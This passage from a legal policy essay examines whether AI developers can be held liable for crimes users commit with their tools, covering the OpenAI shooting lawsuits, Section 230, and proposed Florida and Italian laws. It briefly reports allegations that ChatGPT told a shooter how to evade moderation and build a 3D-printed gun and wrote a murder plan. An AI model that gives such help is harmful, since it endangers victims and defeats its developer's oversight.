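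The Court contrasted both cases with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. A typical physician used 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this doctor was buying at least 300 times the usual amount. The pharmacy also gave him discounts, pressed him to buy more and carried on after law enforcement warned it, and together with these sales, that was enough for a criminal conviction.

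The third recent case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026), was about copyright. Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) recounts that over about two years, a monitoring firm working for Sony Music sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers suspected of piracy. A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider either encouraged the infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement". The result was unanimous, but AIPLA's *Supreme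 Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor would have left room for other forms of secondary liability.

Under these rules, a voice-cloning service that sold subscriptions to the caller from earlier sections and a million other people did not aid the fraud. It would face a much greater risk of liability if it had advertised the software as a way to sound like somebody's grandson in trouble, or had offered a discount to a customer after the police warned it about him. *Cox* concerned copyright, so it doesn't directly control a fraud case, but its reasoning supports the same conclusion.

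### Why a chatbot is a harder case

Twitter carried other people's messages, whereas a chatbot writes an answer to a would-be offender's question. It is difficult to call that answer a failure to act. If a shop assistant told a customer when a building would be most crowded, knowing that he planned to shoot people there, nobody would describe the assistant as passive.

But the shop assistant is guilty because of what they know and intend, and the law doesn't recognise a chatbot as knowing or intending anything. Prosecutors therefore have to look for knowledge and intent among the company's staff. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Probably no one at an AI company wants its customers to commit murder. A developer that knows in general that some users are dangerous is much like the gun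 makers in *Smith & Wesson*.

Negligence is a more promising claim because it doesn't require intent. Victims can argue that the company should have warned the police about a dangerous user. People generally have no duty to stop someone else's crime, but in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens. Victims can also argue that the company was careless in building a product that gives practical help to attackers. This argument doesn't depend on *Tarasoff*, because the company's own product added to the danger. But victims must prove that the help made a difference, which is hard if the attacker could have found the same facts with a search engine.

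### Cases after violent crimes

Both arguments are now before American courts. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat and recommended contacting the police, and that the company's public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

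In April, seven families sued OpenAI over a school shooting, and another 30 people sued in September, alleging negligence and aiding and abetting. The aiding claim looks weak for the shooter's flagged account, because OpenAI closed it rather than helping her. The claim would be stronger if her second account showed that ChatGPT gave her practical help. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT told her how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. Even with that evidence, the plaintiffs would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant to help her.

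OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that it has no duty like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person". It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the user's conversations selectively, and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help OpenAI against the claim that its product assisted her, but less against the claim that it should have noticed her, since a user who triggers 1,800 refusals is presumably unusual.

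The Florida cases are mainly about the content of ChatGPT's answers. A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. State authorities say ChatGPT gave the accused, Phoenix Ikner, information about guns, ammunition and the busiest times and places on campus. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026 (PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned. By October it was asking a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

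Florida also opened a criminal investigation. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office relied on a state law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The office demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and police referrals, along with lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff. "If ChatGPT were a person," Attorney General James Uthmeier said, "it would be facing charges for murder." Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors may have requested the names to look for a human with a guilty mind, but nothing made public so far suggests that they have found one. The office later widened the investigation to cover the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, whose accused killer allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a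 body.

Other suits involve killings within families. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to stay or dismiss a suit over a Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions about her (Courthouse News). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a November complaint alleging that the chatbot wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband. If that allegation is true, the case is a much better test of developer liability than one involving a list of busy hours on a campus, because an innocent user would have no need for a murder plan.

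### What Section 230 shields

Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The protection covers only information from "another" content provider, and the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes a new paragraph seems to be at least partly responsible for it, so the section probably doesn't apply.

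The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) raised the question of whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations, but the Court decided the case on the same ground as *Taamneh* and left that question open, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains. Justice Gorsuch suggested during oral argument that Section 230 would not protect text written by AI, but his remark is not binding.

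Some uses of AI combine the company's content with somebody else's:

| What the company's system does | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|
| Hosts a fraudster's post | Yes, in general |
| Writes its own advice on planning an attack | Probably not |
| Repeats a web page word for word in answer to a question | Arguable, because someone else wrote the words |
| Reads out the caller's script in a cloned voice | Arguable, because the words are the caller's but the company produced the voice |

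Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions. Where it applies, it overrides inconsistent state law, including state criminal law, so whether it applies matters to Florida's prosecutors as well as to the families.

Even without Section 230 protecting the developer, a plaintiff would still have to prove negligence or intentional help. Developers can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech, although the Florida widow argues that it doesn't cover OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The closest older case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), about a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding and abetting, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, a concession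 no AI company is likely to make.

### Guns: harsh on users, lenient on makers

American law severely punishes people who commit crimes with guns and protects the guns' manufacturers. The mandatory prison terms in section 924(c) for using a gun in a crime date from 1968. In the late 1990s, cities began suing the industry over the cost of gun crime. Chicago's suit in 1998 named 22 manufacturers, 12 shops and four distributors. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most civil suits against gun companies over a third party's criminal use of a gun. The same Act added a 15-year minimum sentence to section 924(c) for using armour-piercing ammunition in a violent or drug-trafficking crime.

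The protection has exceptions. Victims can still sue over some defects, over a dealer who hands a gun to someone obviously dangerous, and over a company's knowing violation of a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm. *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how courts have disagreed about the marketing exception. Connecticut's highest court let the families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue the gun maker Remington under an ordinary consumer-protection law over its militaristic advertising, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. Federal appeals courts had been less willing to apply the exception to general laws such as public nuisance. Plaintiffs can therefore sometimes sue under a technology-neutral law despite the protection, but they can't rely on courts to allow it.

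The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act omits a proposed amendment that would have kept gun companies liable for recklessness or gross negligence. For AI, that omission matters more than the basic idea of a liability shield. A manufacturer can reasonably object to paying damages for a murder a stranger commits with a rifle it sold lawfully and carefully, but not if it ignored an obvious and inexpensive precaution. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found the Act increased the supply of handguns, as one would expect if companies no longer have to allow for the cost of lawsuits.

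A supporter of AI developers could argue for the same arrangement, in which offenders who use AI get longer sentences and the makers of lawful tools are left alone. This has some logic, because an AI enhancement treats the offender's choice of tool as the source of the extra danger. But by adopting an enhancement, the legislature also accepts that the tool makes crime more dangerous, which leads people to ask why its maker need not do anything about that danger.

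So far, the places that have raised penalties for users have gone on to consider criminal liability for developers. Florida increased the penalty for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material in March 2026 and proposed criminal penalties for AI companies in September. Italy's aggravating factor for AI use took effect in October 2025, and its government announced an offence aimed partly at developers the following June. Two examples don't show that penalties for users lead to liability for developers, and high-profile shootings probably did more than the earlier law to prompt Florida's proposal. But the examples are evidence against the idea that punishing users satisfies the demand to hold someone responsible. Congress did not shield gun makers from liability until 37 years after it enacted section 924(c), which punishes the use of guns in crimes, and it did so because of lawsuits against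 them.

### Florida, Italy and Washington

Uthmeier announced the Florida plan on 8 September 2026. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the plan would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. His office did not publish a full bill or specify what a company would have to know or intend. At the press conference he asked what "intentionality" executives had shown and how aware they were of the crimes, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). He was right to ask about intent and awareness, and the bill needs to define what it requires of each.

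If the final text requires intent, it will add little to Florida's existing aiding-and-abetting law. If it requires only that the chatbot "participated" in a crime, a company could be convicted because its software corrected the grammar in a ransom note. Recklessness would be a sensible standard between the two. Prosecutors would have to prove that managers knew the system was giving a particular kind of dangerous help and unreasonably failed to fix it.

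Italy's justice minister, Carlo Nordio, announced a proposed offence for people who design AI systems, fail to build in security measures or tamper with how the systems work, where this creates a "real danger" to life, personal safety or national security (LaPresse). He said it would fill gaps that appear as new technologies become established. Italy's 2025 AI law had already required the government to create offences for omitting safety measures, whether intentionally or through negligence.

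The offence has an important advantage over Florida's plan because it doesn't depend on whether a user commits a crime. A developer that leaves out an essential safeguard is equally careless either way. The offence's limits are also reasonable for a criminal law. For example, the developer of a voice-cloning service would not normally commit the offence, because voice-clone fraud threatens people's savings rather than their lives.

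The White House, by contrast, recommended in 2026 that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. President Trump had issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to limit state AI regulation (Jacksonville Today, *AI 'Bill of Rights' proposed in Florida Senate*, 2025). An executive order can't override a state's criminal law by itself, so the recommendation needs an Act of Congress to take effect.

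| | Florida plan | Italian offence | White House recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it concerns | Companies that own, control or distribute an AI system | People who design AI systems, omit safeguards or tamper with them | AI developers |
| What triggers it | The system takes part in a crime | Real danger to life, safety or national security | A third party breaks the law using the model |
| Effect | Fines, restitution, court monitoring or suspension of business in Florida | Criminal punishment | States could not penalise the developer |
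| State of mind | Not specified | Intent or negligence, under the 2025 law | Not specified |
| Status | Uthmeier plans to seek it in the session that starts in March 2027 | Announced after a cabinet meeting on 10 June 2026 | Only Congress can enact it |

The federal recommendation would block Florida's plan if Congress adopted it as worded. It could also go further than the gun-maker shield, depending on whether Congress added exceptions and whether "penalise" covered ordinary negligence suits as well as prosecutions and fines. Without exceptions, a developer that knowingly served a criminal might escape state liability entirely. A narrower federal law could stop states from imposing strict liability for users' crimes while still letting them punish intentional help and recklessness.

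### Who can prevent misuse most cheaply?

Economists of law often recommend putting liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The offender fits that description, since not committing a crime costs nothing, but the threat of punishment does little to deter fraudsters whom the police rarely catch, and the developer may be able to take the next cheapest precaution. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Smith & Wesson* (2025) points out that companies in general have no incentive to reduce harm to others if the activity that causes it is profitable and somebody else bears the cost.

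Suppose a voice-cloning service requires each customer to have the person whose voice they are copying confirm consent by reading out a random sentence. The check costs 50 cents per voice. If one voice in 5,000 would otherwise be used in a $40,000 fraud, the expected loss is $8 per voice. A check that stops only a quarter of those frauds saves $2 per voice, four times its cost. Because the check costs less than the loss it prevents, a service that skips it is negligent under the Hand formula.

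No similar check exists for a chatbot that helps write letters. A message asking a grandfather for money looks the same whether the sender is his grandson or a thief, and the developer can't tell which without intruding on all its users. The bank that handles the payment can more easily notice that an 80-year-old is sending his savings to a new account overseas. Making the developer pay merely because its name is on the software would be wasteful.

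Suppose one user in a million is planning a violent attack, and a monitoring system flags 99% of those users and 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 other people. Sending every flagged conversation to the police would make the real threats hard to find and expose the conversations of many harmless users, such as novelists. Trained reviewers can narrow the list, so for violent threats, a duty to review serious flags carefully makes more sense than a duty to report them all.

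A badly designed duty could also discourage monitoring. OpenAI faces the failure-to-warn claims partly because its systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge account. If developers were liable only when they had actual knowledge, their safest policy would be not to monitor. Internet services had the same problem in 1995, when a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year to stop the law from punishing services that tried to remove harmful posts. It would be better to judge AI developers by what reasonable monitoring would have revealed.

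### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer then can't review users' conversations, close their accounts, or withdraw the model after discovering a problem. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

A duty to monitor users is therefore meaningless for such a model. Liability for closed services alone would give offenders a reason to switch to published models, just as a penalty for commercial voice cloning might push fraudsters towards private software. But making the developer liable for everything anyone does with a published model would probably end open releases by universities and small companies, along with the lawful research and private uses that depend on them. It might not stop releases from countries where an American judgment is hard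 to enforce.

A developer's remaining chance to take precautions is before release, when it can test how much the model would help someone commit a serious crime, compared with existing tools, and how easily users can remove its safeguards. Under a negligence rule, a court could consider whether releasing the model was reasonable given those results. Florida's "practical control" wording doesn't deal with this well, because an open-weight developer controls design and training but not deployment. The Italian offence is clearer about people who modify a model later, since it covers tampering.

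### The implant suppliers

The best evidence on the danger of extending liability to suppliers comes from medicine. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients with failed jaw and breast implants sued large chemical companies that had supplied materials for the devices. DuPont had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant. It won almost all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales. Several big suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

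Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after the litigation. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall significantly, so the litigation harmed innovation by the suppliers' customers rather than the suppliers' own research. In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers from most of these suits if they had not made or sold the implant themselves and had met the agreed specifications.

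The study supports caution about suing a company that provides a general-purpose model to hundreds of smaller businesses. If a start-up builds a tutoring app on the model and pays the developer $2,000 a year, the developer could easily decide that the account isn't worth the risk of a lawsuit. The start-up would then lose its supplier, even if the developer would have won in court.

The comparison with DuPont is much weaker for a company that runs its own chatbot. Implants were a tiny market that DuPont could leave with little effect on its business, while chatbots are OpenAI's main business. DuPont also had no say in how surgeons used the implant, whereas OpenAI sets its chatbot's rules and can read flagged conversations. And a drop in patents is not necessarily a loss to society, because the abandoned devices might have been dangerous, and patent counts don't measure that.

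### A safe harbour for developers

One compromise is a safe harbour, which protects developers from some kinds of liability if they meet a set standard. The safe harbours discussed earlier instead protect researchers who test AI. Texas has a limited version for developers. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI but doesn't make a company liable when another person uses its system in one of those ways. It also protects companies that find their own violations through internal review, if they substantially follow a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST. The RISE Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would protect developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided that the developers publish technical details about those products. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't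 pass it.

The case for a safe harbour is strongest for small developers. A company of five people that has never been sued may not know what "reasonable care" requires, but it can follow a list of required tests. A safe harbour would also let developers monitor users without creating evidence against themselves. It would also protect them from hindsight, since jurors see a user's conversation only after a crime such as murder, when its meaning looks obvious.

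The objections to a written standard are serious. It can become outdated within months, because the evidence on AI and hacking has changed quickly. The companies with the most expertise would do much of the drafting, and might write down what they already do. Compliance could become mere paperwork. A victim who would have won under ordinary negligence law would get nothing, even if the developer had known about a danger that the standard left out.

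A safe harbour also gives companies a reason to act only if they would be liable without it. Copyright law protects internet providers that adopt and reasonably enforce a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. After *Cox*, a provider that merely knows about infringement isn't liable, so it has much less reason to adopt such a policy. A safe harbour from aiding-and-abetting claims would have the same problem, since *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* already protect most developers from those claims. A safe harbour would be useful to most developers only if it covered negligence claims or breaches of new statutory duties.

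On balance, developers who meet the standard should be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but victims should be able to rebut that presumption. It should not apply if the developer's staff knew about a specific threat and ignored it, and it should expire unless the regulator renews the standard every year or two. For open-weight models, the standard should cover testing before release.

The wording of a safe harbour could decide cases such as the Tumbler Ridge suits. After the first of these were filed, OpenAI described its policy as notifying the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk" to others. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators found the threat credible. If a safe harbour copied OpenAI's wording, the company could still argue that a threat eight months before the shooting wasn't imminent, and the families might lose on that point.

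## Keeping the law current as AI becomes ordinary

A penalty for using a technology can go out of date when nearly every offender uses the technology, because the penalty no longer separates worse offenders from ordinary ones. It can also go out of date because it fits so few cases that courts never apply it. The US federal sentencing guidelines contain examples of both.

### A computer in almost every case

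In the *Sex Crimes Against Children Prevention Act of 1995*, Congress ordered the U.S. Sentencing Commission to raise the offence level for child pornography (US law's term for images of child sexual abuse) by at least two if the offender used a computer to advertise or send the images. The increase took effect in November 1996. The Commission's *The History of the Child Pornography Guidelines* (2009) reports that about 28% of federal child pornography offenders used a computer in 1995, so the increase initially applied to a minority.

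Even then, it was doubtful that this minority was worse than the rest. Using a computer could make the crime worse if the offender spread images widely or exposed children to them, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission told Congress in 1996 that the federal cases so far typically involved neither. The Commission said it would monitor how offenders used computers and amend the guidelines as appropriate.

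By fiscal 2007, 84.5% of cases involved a computer, and a year later 96.5% did. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2012 report, *Findings, Conclusions, and Recommendations to Congress*, gave a figure of 96.2% for fiscal 2010 and acknowledged that the increase applied "in virtually every case". The Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) again found a rate above 95% for fiscal 2019.

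According to the 2021 report, courts applied the computer increase to 95.4% of people sentenced for distributing images and 96.3% of those sentenced only for possessing them, the less serious offence. By contrast, they applied an increase for a pattern of sexually abusing children to 17.9% of those sentenced for distribution and 9.7% of those sentenced only for possession.

The word "computer" has also come to cover more devices. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Computer Crimes* (2025) explains that courts have held that the statutory definition includes mobile phones and cloud servers, though it still excludes automated typewriters and hand-held calculators.

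The two-level computer increase lengthens sentences considerably. A typical first offender convicted of possession starts at level 18, receives 13 levels from four increases that now apply in most cases, and loses three for pleading guilty. The result is level 28, or 78–97 months, compared with level 26, or 63–78 months, without the computer increase.

Judges have responded by giving shorter sentences than the guideline recommends. In *United States v. Dorvee* (2010), a federal appeals court threw out a sentence of 20 years less time served, partly because several of the guideline's increases applied in nearly all cases. The share of sentences within the recommended range fell from 73.3% in fiscal 2005 to 30.0% in fiscal 2019. The increase for using a computer adds only two of the 13 levels, so it explains only part of the decline.

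Once judges stop trusting a guideline, similar offenders can get very different sentences. The Commission found that 119 people convicted of possession with identical guideline calculations received sentences ranging from probation to 228 months.

Computers may have made the whole offence worse, because anyone can now copy an image endlessly. That may justify the longer sentence for everyone, in which case the law should raise the starting level. A separate increase for using a computer gives a shorter sentence to the few offenders who use paper or film, whether or not they did less harm.

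Markers other than technology also lose their meaning. When Congress set tougher penalties for pure methamphetamine in 1988, the average purity was seldom above 50%, and a dealer with purer drugs was probably closer to the source. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, methamphetamine below 90% purity is now rare. High-level suppliers' drugs average 95.2% purity and those of drug organisations' employees 93.3%, so courts can infer almost nothing about a dealer's role from purity.

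### Other increases for using a computer

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's manual also adds two levels for using a computer in 11 other guidelines:

| Offence | What the offender must have used the computer for |
|---|---|
| Sexual abuse (four guidelines) | Persuading a minor to take part, or in some cases arranging travel |
| Commercial sex involving minors | Luring the minor or finding customers |
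| Producing child sexual abuse images | Luring a minor or seeking participants |
| Running a child exploitation enterprise | Any part of the offence |
| Distributing obscene material | Any part of the offence |
| Dealing in drugs, their ingredients or drug-making equipment (three guidelines) | Mass-marketing online |

Most of these increases should become outdated more slowly than the child pornography increase because they require a particular use of a computer. A drug dealer who texts one customer, for example, is not mass-marketing. But even a specific use can become common. In *United States v. Cramer* (2015), the Second Circuit held that the increase for commercial sex involving minors applies to a defendant who gets to know a minor by computer and then entices the minor in other ways. As more relationships begin online, more defendants will meet that test.

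### Increases that courts never applied

During its 2025–26 amendment cycle, the U.S. Sentencing Commission checked how often courts had applied each of the guidelines' 298 "specific offense characteristics", which are mostly increases for particular features of an offence. It deleted 26 that no court had applied in the last five fiscal years and that courts had applied rarely, if ever, over 25 years.

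The Commission gave two general explanations. In some cases, courts rarely used the underlying guideline at all. In others they used it fairly often, but the particular increase hardly ever applied. It did not say which explanation fitted each provision, though the wording offers some clues:

| Deleted increase | Levels | Probable reason for disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene telephone messages that a minor heard, or obscene broadcasts during the day | 4 | The business of "dial-a-porn" faded |
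| Invading a protected computer, under the trespass guideline | Depended on the loss | Narrow from the start, because most hacking falls under the fraud guideline |
| Publishing restricted personal data about officials and certain others | 8, or 10 if by computer | Narrow from the start, because it required a conviction under one particular statute |
| Using body armour in another felony | 4 | Narrow, and a separate adjustment covers drug trafficking and violent crimes |
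| Evading military service while a draft is under way | 6 | The United States has drafted nobody since 1973 |

Only in the first case did the technology clearly go out of date. Both hacking and posting people's home addresses online are easier than they were 25 years ago. The deleted computer increases therefore show that a legislature can write a provision too narrowly even when the conduct it targets is spreading.

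Deleting an unused provision can do harm. Posting a federal judge's home address online to encourage violence used to carry a base offense level of 9 plus a ten-level increase, for a range of 30–37 months. Without the increase, the range is 4–10 months. The guidelines are advisory, so a judge can still impose a longer sentence, but would have to explain why.

### Neutral rules drift too

The child pornography guideline has a separate increase for distributing images, which doesn't depend on any named technology. Its 1990 version measured distribution by the retail value of the material. File-sharing programs later let strangers copy files from a user's computer without any contact between them. The Commission found no offender who had used such a program in the 345 cases it examined from fiscal 2002. In a sample from early fiscal 2012, 85.3% of distributors had used one.

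As a result, an increase that had mostly applied to people who sold or swapped images also came to cover people who had left a program running. In 2012 the Commission recommended distinguishing more carefully between kinds of distribution while keeping the rule "technology-neutral". In 2016 it fixed one problem itself by amending the basic distribution increase to require that the offender acted knowingly.

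The sentencing increase for sophisticated means has drifted similarly. The official commentary's example is a telemarketing fraud with its main office in one jurisdiction and its callers in another. Setting that up once took leases, telephone lines and a manager at each site. Now a fraudster with a laptop can rent an internet phone service and hire callers abroad in an afternoon. Public complaints that judges treat commonplace technologies as sophisticated are therefore unsurprising. The definition requires "especially complex" conduct, which ought to exclude whatever has become easy, but judges also rely on old examples and earlier decisions.

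Judges can correct drift in a neutral rule more easily, because no statute requires an increase for the phone service. But legislatures have more trouble noticing it, because the Commission's figures show how many people received the increase for sophisticated means, but not how many received it for using encryption, a shell company or AI.

Even fixed dollar amounts lose value with inflation, which is why the Commission raised its dollar thresholds in 2026. It could use a consumer price index to calculate the increase, but no similar index measures how sophisticated a crime is.

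### AI starts where computers ended up

When the penalty increase for using a computer was introduced, most of the relevant offenders didn't use one. AI already has more than a billion users, including the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, so an increase for any use of AI in fraud could apply to nearly everyone in parts of the scam business as soon as it took effect. An increase for using AI in burglary would take longer to apply so widely, because AI is less useful to burglars.

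A legislature can also err by naming a technique too precisely. In 2020 Congress passed the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, which supported research into detecting fakes. It referred to the method behind many early deepfakes, but within a few years most leading image generators used a different one. The outdated reference did little harm in a research law, but a criminal penalty with the same wording would have failed to cover most new deepfakes or led to disputes in court over the software's design.

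A law that describes what the AI did, such as imitating a real person to deceive a victim, avoids that problem but can still become outdated. If most telephone fraudsters eventually clone a relative's voice, cloning will no longer distinguish the worst of them. The underlying fraud might then deserve a higher starting level, but the legislature would need some way of noticing that cloning had become common.

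### What to record, and when to review

The US federal courts already have most of the reporting process in place. Within 30 days of a judgment, they must send the Commission the charging document, plea agreement, presentence report, judgment and statement of reasons. Commission staff then record which increases the court applied. When a court applies an increase for using AI, staff should also record what the AI did. For the 2021 report, they had to go back through 1,340 cases to collect details missing from the routine data. Recording such details from the start would be less work.

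The law should then require a review when the sentence increase applies too often, with separate thresholds for each type of offence, because an average across fraud and burglary would hide the problem in both. Half of all sentences for an offence would be a reasonable upper threshold. On the Commission's figures, the increase for computer use in child pornography cases passed that point by fiscal 2007, five years before the Commission asked Congress for power to change the rule. A review should also follow if the increase applies about as often to the least serious offenders as to the most serious.

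A lower threshold is informative only if there are enough cases. Suppose an increase ought to apply to 5% of sentences under a guideline. If courts sentence only 20 people under it in five years, there is a 36% chance that none of them will qualify, so staff could infer little from a zero. With 200 people, the chance is less than one in 10,000, and a zero suggests that the wording is too narrow, the conduct has disappeared or prosecutors aren't using the provision. Staff would have to read some of the cases to find out which.

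These figures count cases where a court applied the increase, not cases where the offender used AI. Plea bargaining could keep the rate at 20% even if 90% of offenders used AI. The random sample of cases needed to measure deterrence would also show the gap between the two rates.

### Power to amend, and an expiry date

A review is useful only if the reviewers can act on it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission can move fairly quickly on provisions it controls. It published its proposal to delete the 26 unused increases on 19 December 2025, and the deletions took effect on 1 November 2026. But Congress directly ordered the computer increase, so the Commission asked in 2012 for express authority to revise such provisions. By 2021 Congress had not granted it, and the increase remains in the manual 30 years after it took effect.

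If Congress ever orders an AI increase, the order should therefore allow the Commission to narrow or repeal the increase once the figures cross a threshold. The Commission could also let a defendant show that the use of AI was routine for that offence and did not increase the harm. Its 2026 rule on fentanyl-related substances is similar. It presumes that they deserve the same treatment as other fentanyl analogues, but lets a defendant show that a particular substance is much weaker. Defendants may struggle to prove that a use of AI was routine, so the Commission should publish its figures.

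Congress may override the Commission. In 1991, the Commission decided to treat people who received child pornography like those who possessed it, not like traffickers. Congress ordered it to reverse the decision and raise the penalties, after votes of 99–0 in the Senate and 414–0 in the House. Few politicians want to defend a lower sentence for a widely condemned crime, which is one reason outdated penalties last.

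An expiry date makes it easier to drop a penalty, because the penalty ends unless legislators vote to keep it. Congress put one in the 1994 federal assault weapons ban, along with a required study of the ban's effects, and the ban lapsed after ten years when Congress did not renew it. The ban's supporters would call that the weakness of expiry dates, since inaction can end a useful law as easily as a useless one. Legislators may also renew a law without much thought to avoid looking soft on crime.

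A five-year sunset would suit an AI enhancement, with the Commission's report due a year before it expires. Five years should be long enough for cases to reach sentencing, though perhaps not for good evidence on deterrence. Federal law normally preserves penalties for crimes committed before a temporary statute expires, so offenders could not escape a statutory penalty by delaying their trials. For a guideline increase, the Commission would have to specify whether the date of the crime or the date of sentencing counts, because judges ordinarily use the manual in force at sentencing.

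A legislature should give a new offence a compulsory review date but no automatic expiry. If an offence of making sexual deepfakes expires, the conduct may become legal again, whereas a fraudster still faces the ordinary sentence after an enhancement for AI-enabled fraud expires.
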